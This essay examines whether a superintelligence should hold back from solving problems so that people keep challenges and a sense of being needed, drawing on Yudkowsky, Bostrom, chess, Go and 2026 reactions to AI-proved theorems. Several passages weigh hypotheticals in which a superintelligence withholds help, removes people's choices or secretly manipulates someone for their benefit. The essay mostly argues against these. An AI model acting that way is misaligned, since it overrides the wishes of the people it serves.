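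Learning can be like either run. Someone who needs to understand parity for an exam tomorrow should copy the insight if she can. Someone who wants to work it out for herself can't get that by copying. Most people want some of both. The theorem-lover wants to understand the theorem soon, but she also wants to find the proof herself, and the longer she takes to find it, the longer she waits to understand. This trade-off doesn't trap her, because she can look in the drawer if the search stops being worth the wait.

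### A corridor at the edge of the screen

An easy way out may spoil a challenge even for someone who never takes it. Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) asks the reader to imagine a computer game with a side corridor that bypasses every enemy and gives the player all the items and experience on the way to the goal. The corridor is "always visible, out of the corner of your eye". You refuse to take it because it would cheat you of the game you paid for. But Yudkowsky thinks you would still enjoy the game less, because you would know with every alien you shot that there was an easier path. He also imagines a devil who ruins a man's life by offering him wishes, even though the man never accepts them.

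Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people, unlike an ideally rational agent, can't ignore options they know are worse. Choosing takes effort, and people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may mostly notice the thirteen she gave up. He also recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests. This research now looks weaker. By 2009 a commenter had linked to work that found no significant effect of offering more choices, and in 2016 a replication in 23 laboratories found almost no sign that using self-control makes people worse at it soon afterwards.

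The corridor example doesn't depend on those findings, though the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. One commenter on *Harmful Options* said that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can get round almost every obstacle by crawling through the ventilation system, and that this undermines the rest of a well-designed game even though nobody has to do it. Another plays *Skyrim* on its harder settings, which he can lower at any time. The temptation to do so after every difficult battle takes away some of his pleasure but leaves most of it, and he still finds the game more satisfying overall than it would be on an easy setting.

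Marathon runners seem less troubled by shortcuts, possibly because their rules forbid using a car. The rules of *Deus Ex* allow players to use the ventilation shafts, so a player who avoids them is following a stricter rule that she made up and the designers didn't plan for. She also has to keep deciding whether to follow it. If this explains the difference, the remedy is a better rule, and the shortcut can still exist outside the game.

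### Who should make the rule

A commenter on *Harmful Options* said the hard question was whom you trust to remove your choices, and hoped that people could at least trust themselves. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be simple if people always knew when to trust themselves. He thought adults were very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who hadn't chosen to trust them. He left open whether the same was true of a mind far more intelligent than ours, which might know for certain that a person would choose wrongly.

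For self-set challenges, that last possibility hardly matters, because choosing wrongly does so little harm. If the *Skyrim* player gives in and lowers the difficulty, his evening is slightly duller. A superintelligence would need a much better reason than that to take the setting away from him. It could instead let him lock the setting before he started, which would spare him the temptation without affecting anyone who prefers an easy game.

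The week's delay that the theorem-lover could arrange before seeing a proof is a lock of this kind, and she could extend it until spring. If she begs for the proof in February, the superintelligence will have to refuse her, but she asked for the delay herself, and everyone else can still read the proof. She would have to decide whether and when she can cancel the delay. If she can cancel it at any moment, she will still see an easy way out, but if she can't cancel it at all, she may spend two months on a problem she has come to hate.

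A rule that she invented on her own might always feel a little arbitrary. Other people can help with that. Few marathon runners would have picked 42.195 kilometres, and the distance means something to them partly because so many others have run it. A mathematical society could choose a theorem each year, have the superintelligence seal its proof, and see which members could prove it by December. The members would have rivals, a deadline and a goal that none of them had set alone.

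None of this would satisfy someone who wants the rest of the world to be waiting for her proof. She and everyone else in the society can agree not to look at the superintelligence's version, but they will all know that nobody needs hers.

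## Whether a good life requires being needed

Someone who wants people to be waiting for her proof wants them to be better off because of what she does. She isn't asking for a harder problem or a better rule, and no challenge she sets herself can satisfy that wish.

Suppose a rally driver and a midwife each spend a night driving over an icy mountain pass, and the midwife is on her way to a dangerous birth that nobody else can reach in time. The rally may be the harder drive, and both women chose their work freely. But when the midwife arrives, a mother and baby survive who would otherwise have died. Changing the rules of the rally wouldn't give the driver anything like this, because nobody's life depends on whether she finishes.

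If B is how well things go for everyone else, the amount by which they need her is

N = B(she acts) − B(she doesn't)

N is also a measure of counterfactual dependence, but it measures the difference she makes to other people rather than to her own income. For the midwife, N is the value of two lives. Suppose a superintelligence puts a machine at every bedside that delivers babies as well as she does. N then falls to zero, even if she arrives first and does all the work. If this is a serious loss, it is the best argument for the strong claim, because the superintelligence can prevent it only by taking the machine away.

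A midwife who delivers a baby has still delivered it, even if a superintelligence could have done so. Likewise, if one of two lifeguards pulls a boy out of the sea, she has saved him, even if the other would have done it a few seconds later. A superintelligence could let people do a lot of helping while it stood by like the second lifeguard, and many helpers would be satisfied with that. But this works only where the person is about as good as the machine. If the midwife lost one more baby in ten thousand than the machine would, most parents would probably ask for the machine.

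### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort no longer serves any practical purpose and almost nobody is needed. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, and Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, nature, art and conversation. Deep redundancy also removes the practical point of what people do for themselves. People don't need to jog if tiny robots can exercise their muscles while they sleep, or to study French if a machine can edit it into their brains.

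In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Without these necessities, people might lose the pride they take in supporting a family, and even small projects like redecorating a room. The Independent describes his defence against this futility as having five rings: pleasure, richly textured experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their cultures, which he calls sociocultural entanglement.

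An artificial purpose is a self-set challenge, such as golf. Bostrom accepts that some people will find such purposes fake. A natural purpose exists for some reason beyond wanting something to do, and he thinks some natural purposes would survive. Suppose Amir wants Bea's wishes to come true, and Bea wishes for him to do a certain task himself. Amir can't hand the task to a machine, because then Bea wouldn't get her wish. Bostrom admits the example is a little hokey, but he thinks subtler versions are common.

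Bostrom says much less in these interviews about whether a superintelligence should hold back. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he suggests that people with very long lives might not want to learn the answer to every mystery at once. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he says, so they might save some, like champagne from a rare year. But people can make that choice even if a superintelligence knows all the answers, and choosing to stay ignorant wouldn't make anyone else need them.

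The book goes further in a few brief references to zones where people would have to manage without the machines. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, liked these passages best. If a climber falls into a crevasse there, she will die unless another climber pulls her out, so the people in a zone need one another. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind at the bottom and shouts for help, and wonders whether people could agree on a safe word beforehand.

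Such zones would put the strong claim into practice locally, but only for volunteers. A child born in one hasn't volunteered, and it is hard to see why the machines should ignore her appendicitis so that the local surgeon feels needed.

### The achievement gap

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) express more concern about what people might lose at work than Danaher had a year earlier, when he recommended that they leave most production to machines. Adapting Bradford's account, they judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it without relying on luck, how much time and effort she committed, and whether she acted voluntarily. The rally driver can score highly on everything except the value of the result.

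An achievement gap opens when automation leaves people less able to achieve things through their work. This is obvious when a machine takes over a whole job, but Danaher and Nyholm argue that it can also happen to workers who keep their jobs. Some become like a touring musician's road crew, who keep the show running but don't play. A warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route may run all day, but he has no planning to do and doesn't dare to improvise.

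One response they consider is to accept the gap and improve other parts of work, such as independence, skill and companionship. They concede that this may sound unconvincing to someone who spends the day stapling paper.

In a reply, Tigard's *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts the general concern about automation but finds the claim about achievement gaps much less worrying, because that claim rests on several ambiguities. Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that automation opens some gaps, from a strong one, that it causes a net loss. The weak version is easy to believe. Power looms ended many weavers' achievements, but new kinds of work followed. The argument for restraint depends on a net loss, which is more likely with a superintelligence because it could do the new work too.

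Even then, people have other sources of meaning. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Knell and Rüther consider a future in which AI is so efficient that it replaces wage work. They conclude that life would lose specific sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough. This fits the modest claim, since a life can lack something valuable and still be good.

Others are gloomier. According to Big Think, Nyholm now thinks generative AI is opening a "meaning gap", as people hand over activities they found meaningful and get nothing equivalent in return. In his 2025 guest essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes a dread that doesn't depend on when machines take over. He compares leading mathematicians to the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott, and calls worthwhile discoveries a scarce resource. The proofs of 2026 brought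 that date closer without changing his reasons for dread.

Having plenty of other things to do also doesn't make up for losing a particular one. A midwife who gives up her work to machines may be happy as a gardener, but her old job mattered to her partly because of thirty years of births and the grown children who still greet her in the street, and gardening can't replace that history. This is a good reason to let people finish the careers they have built, where that is safe, but a weaker reason to leave problems unsolved forever, because someone born after the change would have no such history to lose.

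### The argument from being needed

A defender of the strong claim could put these worries together as follows:

1. A life goes better if other people need the person living it.
2. Self-set challenges don't make other people need anyone.
3. If a superintelligence does all the good it can, nobody will need anyone else.
4. Being needed is worth more than the harm that unmet needs would cause.
5. So the superintelligence should leave some needs for people to meet.

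This avoids confusing problems that one person hasn't solved with problems that nobody has solved. If a cure already exists, nobody needs her to find it, however little she knows about it.

Philosophers disagree about how much being needed contributes to a life. Hammerton reports that Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning requires people to produce some value in the world as well as be oriented toward the good, and that people in a post-instrumental world couldn't produce any. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough. He develops a theory on which it can be, and he expects utopia to offer better opportunities for this than the present world does.

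Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals or say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a shortage of meaning. An intermediate view seems more plausible than either extreme. A man who is too ill to help anyone can have a meaningful life if he loves music and his friends, but if he used to be a surgeon, he has still lost something. That loss is enough for the argument to work, but it becomes one drawback among many.

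### Running out of people to rescue

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Higher Purpose*, objects to choosing a good cause to brighten up your life, as you might choose living-room curtains. Purpose does tend to go with happiness, but someone who helps others in order to be happy is treating the world as a supply of victims. Yudkowsky thinks people find a real purpose by noticing something outside themselves, such as the hundred thousand people who die of old age every day, and setting out to do something about it.

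It is hard to argue that a superintelligence should hold back for the sake of people who help others. A midwife who cares about mothers wants births to be safe more than she wants to be the one who makes them safe. If she turned down a world without dangerous births so that mothers would keep needing her, we would doubt that she cared about them. Yudkowsky's altruist would sooner "step in front of a train" than ask for more victims to keep herself occupied.

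The benefit of being needed in the fight against ageing is also too small to outweigh the life lost. A hundred thousand deaths a day among eight billion people is one death a day for every 80,000 people. Even on the very generous assumption that the fight gave each of those 80,000 people a full day of being needed, together they would gain about 219 years of it. Without ageing, the person who died might have lived another thousand years.

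A commenter on the essay quoted Greg Egan's story "Border Guards", in which the end of Gandhis and Mandelas is "a kind of loss", but the downtrodden had better things to do than provide a backdrop for heroes. Another commenter proposed that clever egoists should start collecting "good guy points" now, because the points will be the scarcest thing in a happy future. Yudkowsky similarly tells anyone who wants the memory of having saved a life to "get your licks in now", and accepts that this isn't the purest motive.

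Yudkowsky thinks altruists in a good world would still have more than themselves to care about, including their friends and families and ideals such as truth, art and freedom. But there would be no solvable problems so urgent that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine solves them.

Yudkowsky sometimes describes the purpose of a friendly superintelligence as fixing every problem that is more important to fix immediately than by our own efforts. By this description, it would cure ageing at once, but it might leave a problem alone if people's own efforts mattered more than speed. This is consistent with the strong claim, though he names no such problem and says he isn't giving the actual decision rule.

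### Unhappiness kept for someone else's benefit

If keeping people in danger is unacceptable, smaller wants might still give them a reason to need each other. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky's example of managed unhappiness is a loved one who longs to rule a kingdom in the online game EverQuest but can't conquer it alone and would be unhappy if she failed.

He also proposed a gentler version, in which she would be unhappy about not having a kingdom only if software that knew her well predicted that she would conquer one, even if it took a very long time. That way, nobody would suffer over a hopeless wish.

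The weakness is that she could presumably switch the feeling off. Yudkowsky recognized that her partner might then feel he was solving an artificial problem. He also doubted that people should bring unhappiness into a better world just because some important emotions depend on it. He could accept altruism becoming rarer, as long as everyone got to perform at least one altruistic act.

Another possibility was to let people rescue simulated characters. You might play Scully in *The X-Files* and save Mulder, knowing that the AI controlled him but feeling as desperate as if he were real. Yudkowsky thought this might amount to self-delusion, and preferred games with other people.

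Alexander finds some of Bostrom's solutions similarly artificial. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that reaching the top would make a real difference. But a climber who cared about her friend would do better to talk him out of his promise. Alexander thinks a competition that a community cares about, such as the World Cup, is more natural. Football supporters already want their team to win, and they didn't adopt that wish in order to give the players something to do.

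The supporters and the would-be queen of EverQuest need a superintelligence to stay out of the contest, without needing it to leave a disease uncured, because a kingdom it conquered for her wouldn't be the one she wanted to win.

### Needs that only one person can meet

A woman in hospital wants someone to water her plants, and she wants her brother to visit. A machine can water the plants, because that wish is for a result. But it can't fulfil her second wish by sending a kinder and funnier visitor, because she wants a particular person to come.

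Bostrom makes the same point about parents. As with Ana's marathon, it matters what really happened. In his conversation with Bi, he imagines a robot that looks exactly like a child's mother and does everything better than she does. Even if nobody could tell the difference, he thinks something valuable would be lost, because the robot wouldn't be continuing the child's relationship with her.

You can delegate some promises but not others. Your bank can repay fifty pounds for you, but if you promise to sit with a friend the night before his operation, you have to be there. The same is true of traditions. A machine could light the streets for a festival, but Alexander points out that nobody can build a robot to fast for him on Yom Kippur. He also mentions a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, a last request that only they can carry out. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer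 Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech written by an AI. Even if the speech is very good, the couple may be disappointed because they wanted their friend to think about them.

In all these cases, N stays above zero even when a superintelligence can do everything else. The argument's assumption that nobody would need anyone once the superintelligence had done all the good it could is therefore false. Leaving the hospital visit to the brother doesn't support the strong claim either, because that claim is about problems the superintelligence could solve, and it can't solve this one by sending a substitute. It could solve part of the problem by driving him there or curing his fear of hospitals, and it has no reason to refuse. But if it secretly manipulated him into going, his sister might not get the visit she wanted.

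These needs are small compared with the midwife's. Alexander suspects that nobody in Bostrom's utopia could make a unique and interesting contribution to the lives of many living people, but he adds that most people don't do that now. Bostrom thinks quieter reasons for acting might also come to matter more. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. Honouring your ancestors seems a minor duty while children are starving, and it might reasonably take up more of your life once they aren't.

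### Perfect partners

A superintelligence can't be the woman's brother, but it might give her such good company that she stops wanting him to visit. Greenberg says that a friend of his would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but already prefers the AI to some of her other friends. If she eventually prefers it to him as well, she will no longer need him, though nobody will have failed to meet her needs.

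Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* considers the romantic version of this question. It begins with someone's joke that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky uses the word for nonsentient romantic partners, male or female. He imagines men and women retreating to partners designed to suit them, until the sexes live on opposite sides of the galaxy and have nothing to do with each other.

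He admits that most men aren't what most women would most prefer, or vice versa, and that their desires often don't match. But he thinks designing perfect partners is less a solution to this problem than "running away from it". He bets that a few small changes to people's behaviour or desires could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration for many couples, without giving them partners tailored to their wishes.

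One commenter thought Yudkowsky was imagining partners who were too easy. A chess computer plays to win, and a well-designed partner could be just as demanding. That answers the worry about challenge, but such a partner still wouldn't need you. Greenberg says talking to companions that aren't conscious would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom replies that people might stop thinking about the question, or that some companions might be conscious. A conscious companion could need its owner, but building someone with needs so that you can feel useful raises the problem of victims again.

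Withholding companions so that people keep needing each other would be the kind of restraint the strong claim requires, because companions might relieve loneliness. It would also harm some people. Another commenter asked whether a nonsentient lover or involuntary celibacy was worse for the losers in the mating game. Yudkowsky would like humanity to stay together, but he can't quite argue that his wish should bind someone who doesn't share it.

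Leaving it to individual choice isn't a complete answer, because friendship involves two people. If Greenberg's friend turns to an AI, he loses a way of being useful to her without choosing to. A group of friends might all prefer to keep relying on each other, yet each might still turn to the AI on a bad evening because it is more patient and always awake. They could agree to bring certain troubles to one another first. A superintelligence could respect that agreement and also introduce lonely people to others they might like, as one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested with a matchmaking AI. If it still offered a companion to anyone who wanted one, some people would lose friends who preferred their companions.

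## What happened where machines already outperform people

Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. About a dozen years later, a program that strong could run on a phone. People have kept playing each other, even though the program never tires.

The third premise in the argument for restraint is that people keep worthwhile problems only if a superintelligence leaves them unsolved. Chess, Go and now mathematics partly test this premise, because nobody made the machines in these fields hold back. If the premise is right, players and mathematicians should be running out of things worth doing.

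### Keeping engines out of chess

Chess has grown since Kasparov's defeat. The rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation, had fewer than 50,000 players in 1997 and more than 300,000 by the early 2020s, partly because FIDE lowered the minimum rating for inclusion. The website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, though many of those accounts must be idle, and a pandemic and a hit television drama about a chess prodigy drew many of the members. These figures therefore can't show that engines (chess-playing programs) helped the game, but people clearly didn't stop playing because of them.

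Nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, but machines have worked out the positions with seven pieces or fewer, and anyone can look up the best move. A player who reaches one of these endings in a tournament still has to find the moves herself, and grandmasters sometimes fail. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts, or checkers, ends in a draw, and people still play it.

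Chess players protect their contests with rules. FIDE forbids them to take advice or consult notes during a game, or to carry a phone without the arbiter's permission. Some organisers use metal detectors and broadcast the moves late, so that accomplices at home can't help in time. Websites compare players' moves with an engine's and close suspicious accounts. None of this works perfectly. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using his phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE later banned him for six years.

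Correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, gives some idea of what would happen without rules against engines. Its international federation allows them, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. Some people enjoy the analysis, but it has become very hard to win.

Tournament players use engines at home to prepare their opening moves, which has made openings more a matter of memory. Some grandmasters now also play a version of chess, introduced by Bobby Fischer in 1996, that shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements and makes preparation much less useful. Engines used up some of the novelty in chess, but players could create more by changing a rule.

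Chess therefore doesn't support the third premise. It only needs machines to stay out of the contest, and the players arranged that themselves. But chess is an easy case, because nobody outside the game needed to know the right reply to an opening. Each new opponent also gives a player new problems that no machine has solved in advance, while the theorem-lover has no opponent to do this for her.

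### Go after AlphaGo

At least one Go champion took losing to a machine harder. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that he wouldn't be at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

He wasn't exaggerating. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares players on the Elo scale, which rates them by their chances of beating one another. No human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, the weaker player's expected share of wins is

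1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. With d at 1,285, the best human in history could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

Ke Jie, the world number one, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", but he kept playing. Lee, like the person who wants the whole world to be waiting for her proof, seems to have cared about his place among all players, including machines, and no rule for human tournaments could give him that back.

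*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) found that professional Go players made better and more novel decisions after superhuman AI arrived. Novel decisions also became more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it, as estimated by an AI program, with the chance after the program's own choice. They counted a decision as novel if it didn't appear in earlier games.

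Timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused this, but a comparison of Korean players provides better evidence. According to *Computers and chess masters*, those serving in the army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside did. In an earlier study that it describes, the overall quality of players' decisions rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in early 2017, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

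The novelty may be less impressive than it sounds. Researchers compared the moves in 300 years of human Go games with those a program like AlphaGo Zero would choose. The moves matched more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people are copying the machine.

Both findings can be true, because human games can differ more from those of 1990 while becoming more like the machine's. For example, professionals used to think it premature to invade a corner in the first few moves, but the programs often did it. The first professional to copy them made a novel move, and soon many others were making it.

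The Go players were still learning, which is what Yudkowsky means by novelty. They relied less on their own strength because the machine had found the idea, but each of them still had to work out how to use it against a human opponent. They could learn from the machine only because it had found better moves than they had. A program held at the human level to protect their sense of discovery would have left them with less to learn.

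### Hundreds of open problems in one day

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) points out that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it. djbinder also calls the recent rush of AI solutions unprecedented in the history of science.

Many of these solutions arrived at once, on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of papers covering 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, mathematicians can't count on expense to keep a problem open.

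Two days later, Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI, began publishing their reactions. One group theorist looked through the list and found that it included almost all the major open problems in the field. Roman Sauer discovered that the solutions to two quite different problems used a favourite trick of his from a paper on geometry. "I am stunned," he wrote. In the site's *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams says that the era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart is ending, and that this feels sad for those who like solving them.

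OpenAI's model failed to solve more than nine in ten of the 4,000 problems, so there is still plenty that machines haven't done. But the remaining problems may be even harder for people.

### Fresh water and the ocean

The best case for the third premise comes from Terence Tao. Mathematics has infinitely many problems, but Tao (2026) argues that it can still run short of fruitful ones, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but finding it would probably teach nobody anything. A fruitful problem is hard enough to need a new idea, easy enough for someone to make progress on, and connected to other questions. He thinks AI is now using up such problems without replenishing them.

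This is a serious difficulty for the argument from Fun Space, which covers how many problems there are but not how people would find the good ones. Mathematicians have partly relied on difficulty as a guide, because a question that resists the standard methods without being hopeless may lead to something interesting. Tao argues that this signal disappears once AI has made a whole area easy, and that there is no clear frontier beyond which problems are hard for AI. He also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a massive AI effort to solve it first.

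Mathematicians can invent new axioms as easily as chess players can make new problems by shuffling the back row, but most such axioms lead to nothing worth studying. In one of the reactions collected in Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that the mathematical community built up over decades or centuries. These problems gave the community structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

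People have also hoped that clearing away lesser problems would leave better ones. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were years old. Bloom wanted modern methods to solve the more obscure problems and leave a core that was interesting and difficult. This works as long as the core stays within human reach. If AI goes on to solve the core as well, the remaining problems may be either uninteresting or too hard for anyone to solve.

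Tao's argument supports a narrower premise than the original, because the shortage he describes is of problems that are new to mathematics, which researchers need. A learner may do very well with old problems, as Timothy Gowers did at about 11, when he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Gowers began with n = 3, not knowing that Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier.

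He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those differences:

0, 1, 8, 27, 64
1, 7, 19, 37
6, 12, 18
6, 6

The last line is constant, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers noticed that nth powers likewise end in a row of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This got him no nearer to Fermat's theorem, but he recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he understood the topic much better when his teachers reached it later because he had played with it himself.

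The case he worked on had been solved two centuries earlier, but it still gave him happy hours and a real discovery. This is an imperfect counterexample to the third premise, because he didn't know about Euler's proof and meant to go on to the general case, which nobody had proved at the time. A child trying the same thing today can look up a proof of the whole theorem. Some children will try anyway, though perhaps with a more modest goal.

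### Whether to keep some problems for people

Some mathematicians have called for keeping certain problems away from AI, and others for banning AI from mathematical research. András Juhász of Oxford rejects both proposals in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not unsolved problems as such. He imagines cancer researchers announcing that AI could find a cure in weeks, but that the understanding they gain from running experiments is what really matters. He argues that if a mathematical problem is important, leaving it unsolved harms the public, and if it isn't, mathematicians have to explain why anyone pays them to work on it.

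This leaves out theorems that are important but not urgent, where waiting does far less harm than it would with a cancer cure. Juhász mentions work on cancer detection that uses several branches of mathematics, so he could reply that nobody can tell in advance which theorems are urgent. The harm from waiting would then be uncertain, but it could still differ between theorems.

Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), where he calls it "totally untenable" for mathematicians to ask that nobody spoil their fun. He gives three reasons: mathematicians haven't shown that holding back would benefit the public, anyone is entitled to attack an open problem, and no one could enforce a ban once the models were widely available. The first reason would still apply to a single superintelligence that everyone relied on, but the last wouldn't, because the superintelligence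 could decline to solve the problems.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), who uses language models a good deal in his own research, doubts that anyone could draw a sensible line between what a machine may prove and what it may not. He sees no good reason to let it prove a lemma but not the main theorem. This is a practical difficulty for a superintelligence that sets problems aside, because if it will prove any lemma on request, a patient person can get it to prove the whole theorem one piece at a time.

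The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release. AHM's *Statements* (2026) says "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. Aaronson thinks the complaint is absurd and asks whether G. H. Hardy should have said the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ramanujan was one man who wanted to talk about his work and could teach it to Hardy's colleagues, while OpenAI published more than 700 files in a day and left other people to understand them.

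AGMAI, the advisory group that had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their proprietary models, based its recommendations on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group objects to testing on models that other researchers can't use, not to solving the problems. If companies publish results anyway, it wants to know how many similar problems the models failed to solve. The funding it asked for would pay people to understand the mathematics, which the machines had left to them.

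Nobody has taken a representative poll of mathematicians on whether machines should leave some problems for people, and those who write open letters may not be typical. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' declaration within a week. But the declaration says that understanding is the goal, and people can agree with that without wanting any theorem left unproved.

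Gowers declined to sign because he doesn't entirely agree about the goal. He thinks mathematicians range from those who value understanding as a means to solving problems to those who value problems as a means to understanding. He places himself among those who wouldn't put understanding first, and he doesn't want anyone to call that temperament wrong. This difference explains much of the disagreement over what AI has taken away, because a mathematician who wanted to solve a problem loses that chance when AI solves it, while one who wanted understanding has many new proofs to study.

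Even the second kind may keep some of its value. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her. The conjecture would show that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's model proved it. Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable and its central construction bizarre, and told her husband that there might still be a proof using a more natural idea. She can no longer be the first to prove the conjecture, but she may still have that proof to look for.

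### Students who stop trying

The day after OpenAI announced its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, a student came to Gireeja Ranade's office at Berkeley and asked to talk about it as a kind of therapy. Another told her that the models could now do everything from a prompt and that putting in effort no longer appealed. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) adds that many undergraduates in her lab who would once have applied for doctorates now prefer to go straight into industry.

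She worries about ordinary mathematicians, among whom she counts herself, and not that mathematics will die out. As a teenager she trained for the International Mathematical Olympiad and didn't make the team, but her parents let her spend years on hard problems because mathematics was a safe subject that led to good jobs. If mathematics becomes something people do only for love, like some of the humanities, fewer parents may be so patient. She compares it to basketball, where a country that wants one great player has to support after-school basketball for a whole generation.

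Her argument identifies a threat to the modest claim even if there is no shortage of problems. The students still have thousands of theorems they haven't proved, including all those in their textbooks. But they may lose the salary, teachers and peers that made it reasonable to spend ten years learning to prove them. Chess didn't need useful results to get this support, because spectators, sponsors and club members pay for it, whereas mathematics has relied on universities that expect research.

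Henry Bradford, in another of the reactions collected in October, fears that bright young people will no longer have enough incentive to put in the effort the craft requires. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, calls the situation an existential crisis. Mathematical culture judges people by the problems they solve, so machines that solve those problems might leave no room for the people who would have led the subject in twenty years. According to Quanta Magazine, about 150 people at Berkeley interrupted every slide with questions when the mathematician Ken Ono told them that their profession might not exist by the time they graduated.

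Some of the replies are hopeful. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds his colleagues' writing generally positive in tone. Sinisa Slijepcevic, a professor who also runs a company, wrote *Letter to young mathematicians* (2026) with Claude's help. It tells students that this is a major opportunity and criticises the instinct to turn back the clock. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student, opposes using such models at all, but suggests redefining a mathematician as someone who pursues human understanding, and giving credit accordingly.

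Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand the ideas but took much longer than the top students. Nearly all of them gave up on research. Now every mathematician will learn what it is like to be unable to keep up. His memory suggests that being slow is enough to make people leave, even if nobody shuts them out. But those students left a profession that rewarded speed, and they might have stayed in one that no longer expected anyone to be fastest.

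All of this testimony comes from the first few months after a shock. Ranade's students may recover their motivation, or applications may fall further. Go players had several years to adjust before anyone could measure the benefits.

### Writing with help and then without it

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) describes four online experiments in which 3,562 people did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting a message or coming up with ideas. Some had help from generative AI on the first task and then did a different one alone, while others did both alone.

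AI help improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who went from working with AI to working alone felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by about 20 per cent. On a seven-point scale, an 11 per cent fall would take someone from 5 to about 4.5, which is noticeable but far from despair.

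The participants regained some control over their own work but enjoyed it less, so one of Yudkowsky's ingredients increased while another decreased. This resembles the charity run that loses its appeal when people can see an easier way to raise the money. The experiments don't show whether people were bored because the second task was slower without help or because the AI had already done the interesting part of the first. The participants also hadn't chosen these tasks for fun, so the findings may not apply to someone who writes poems in the evening.

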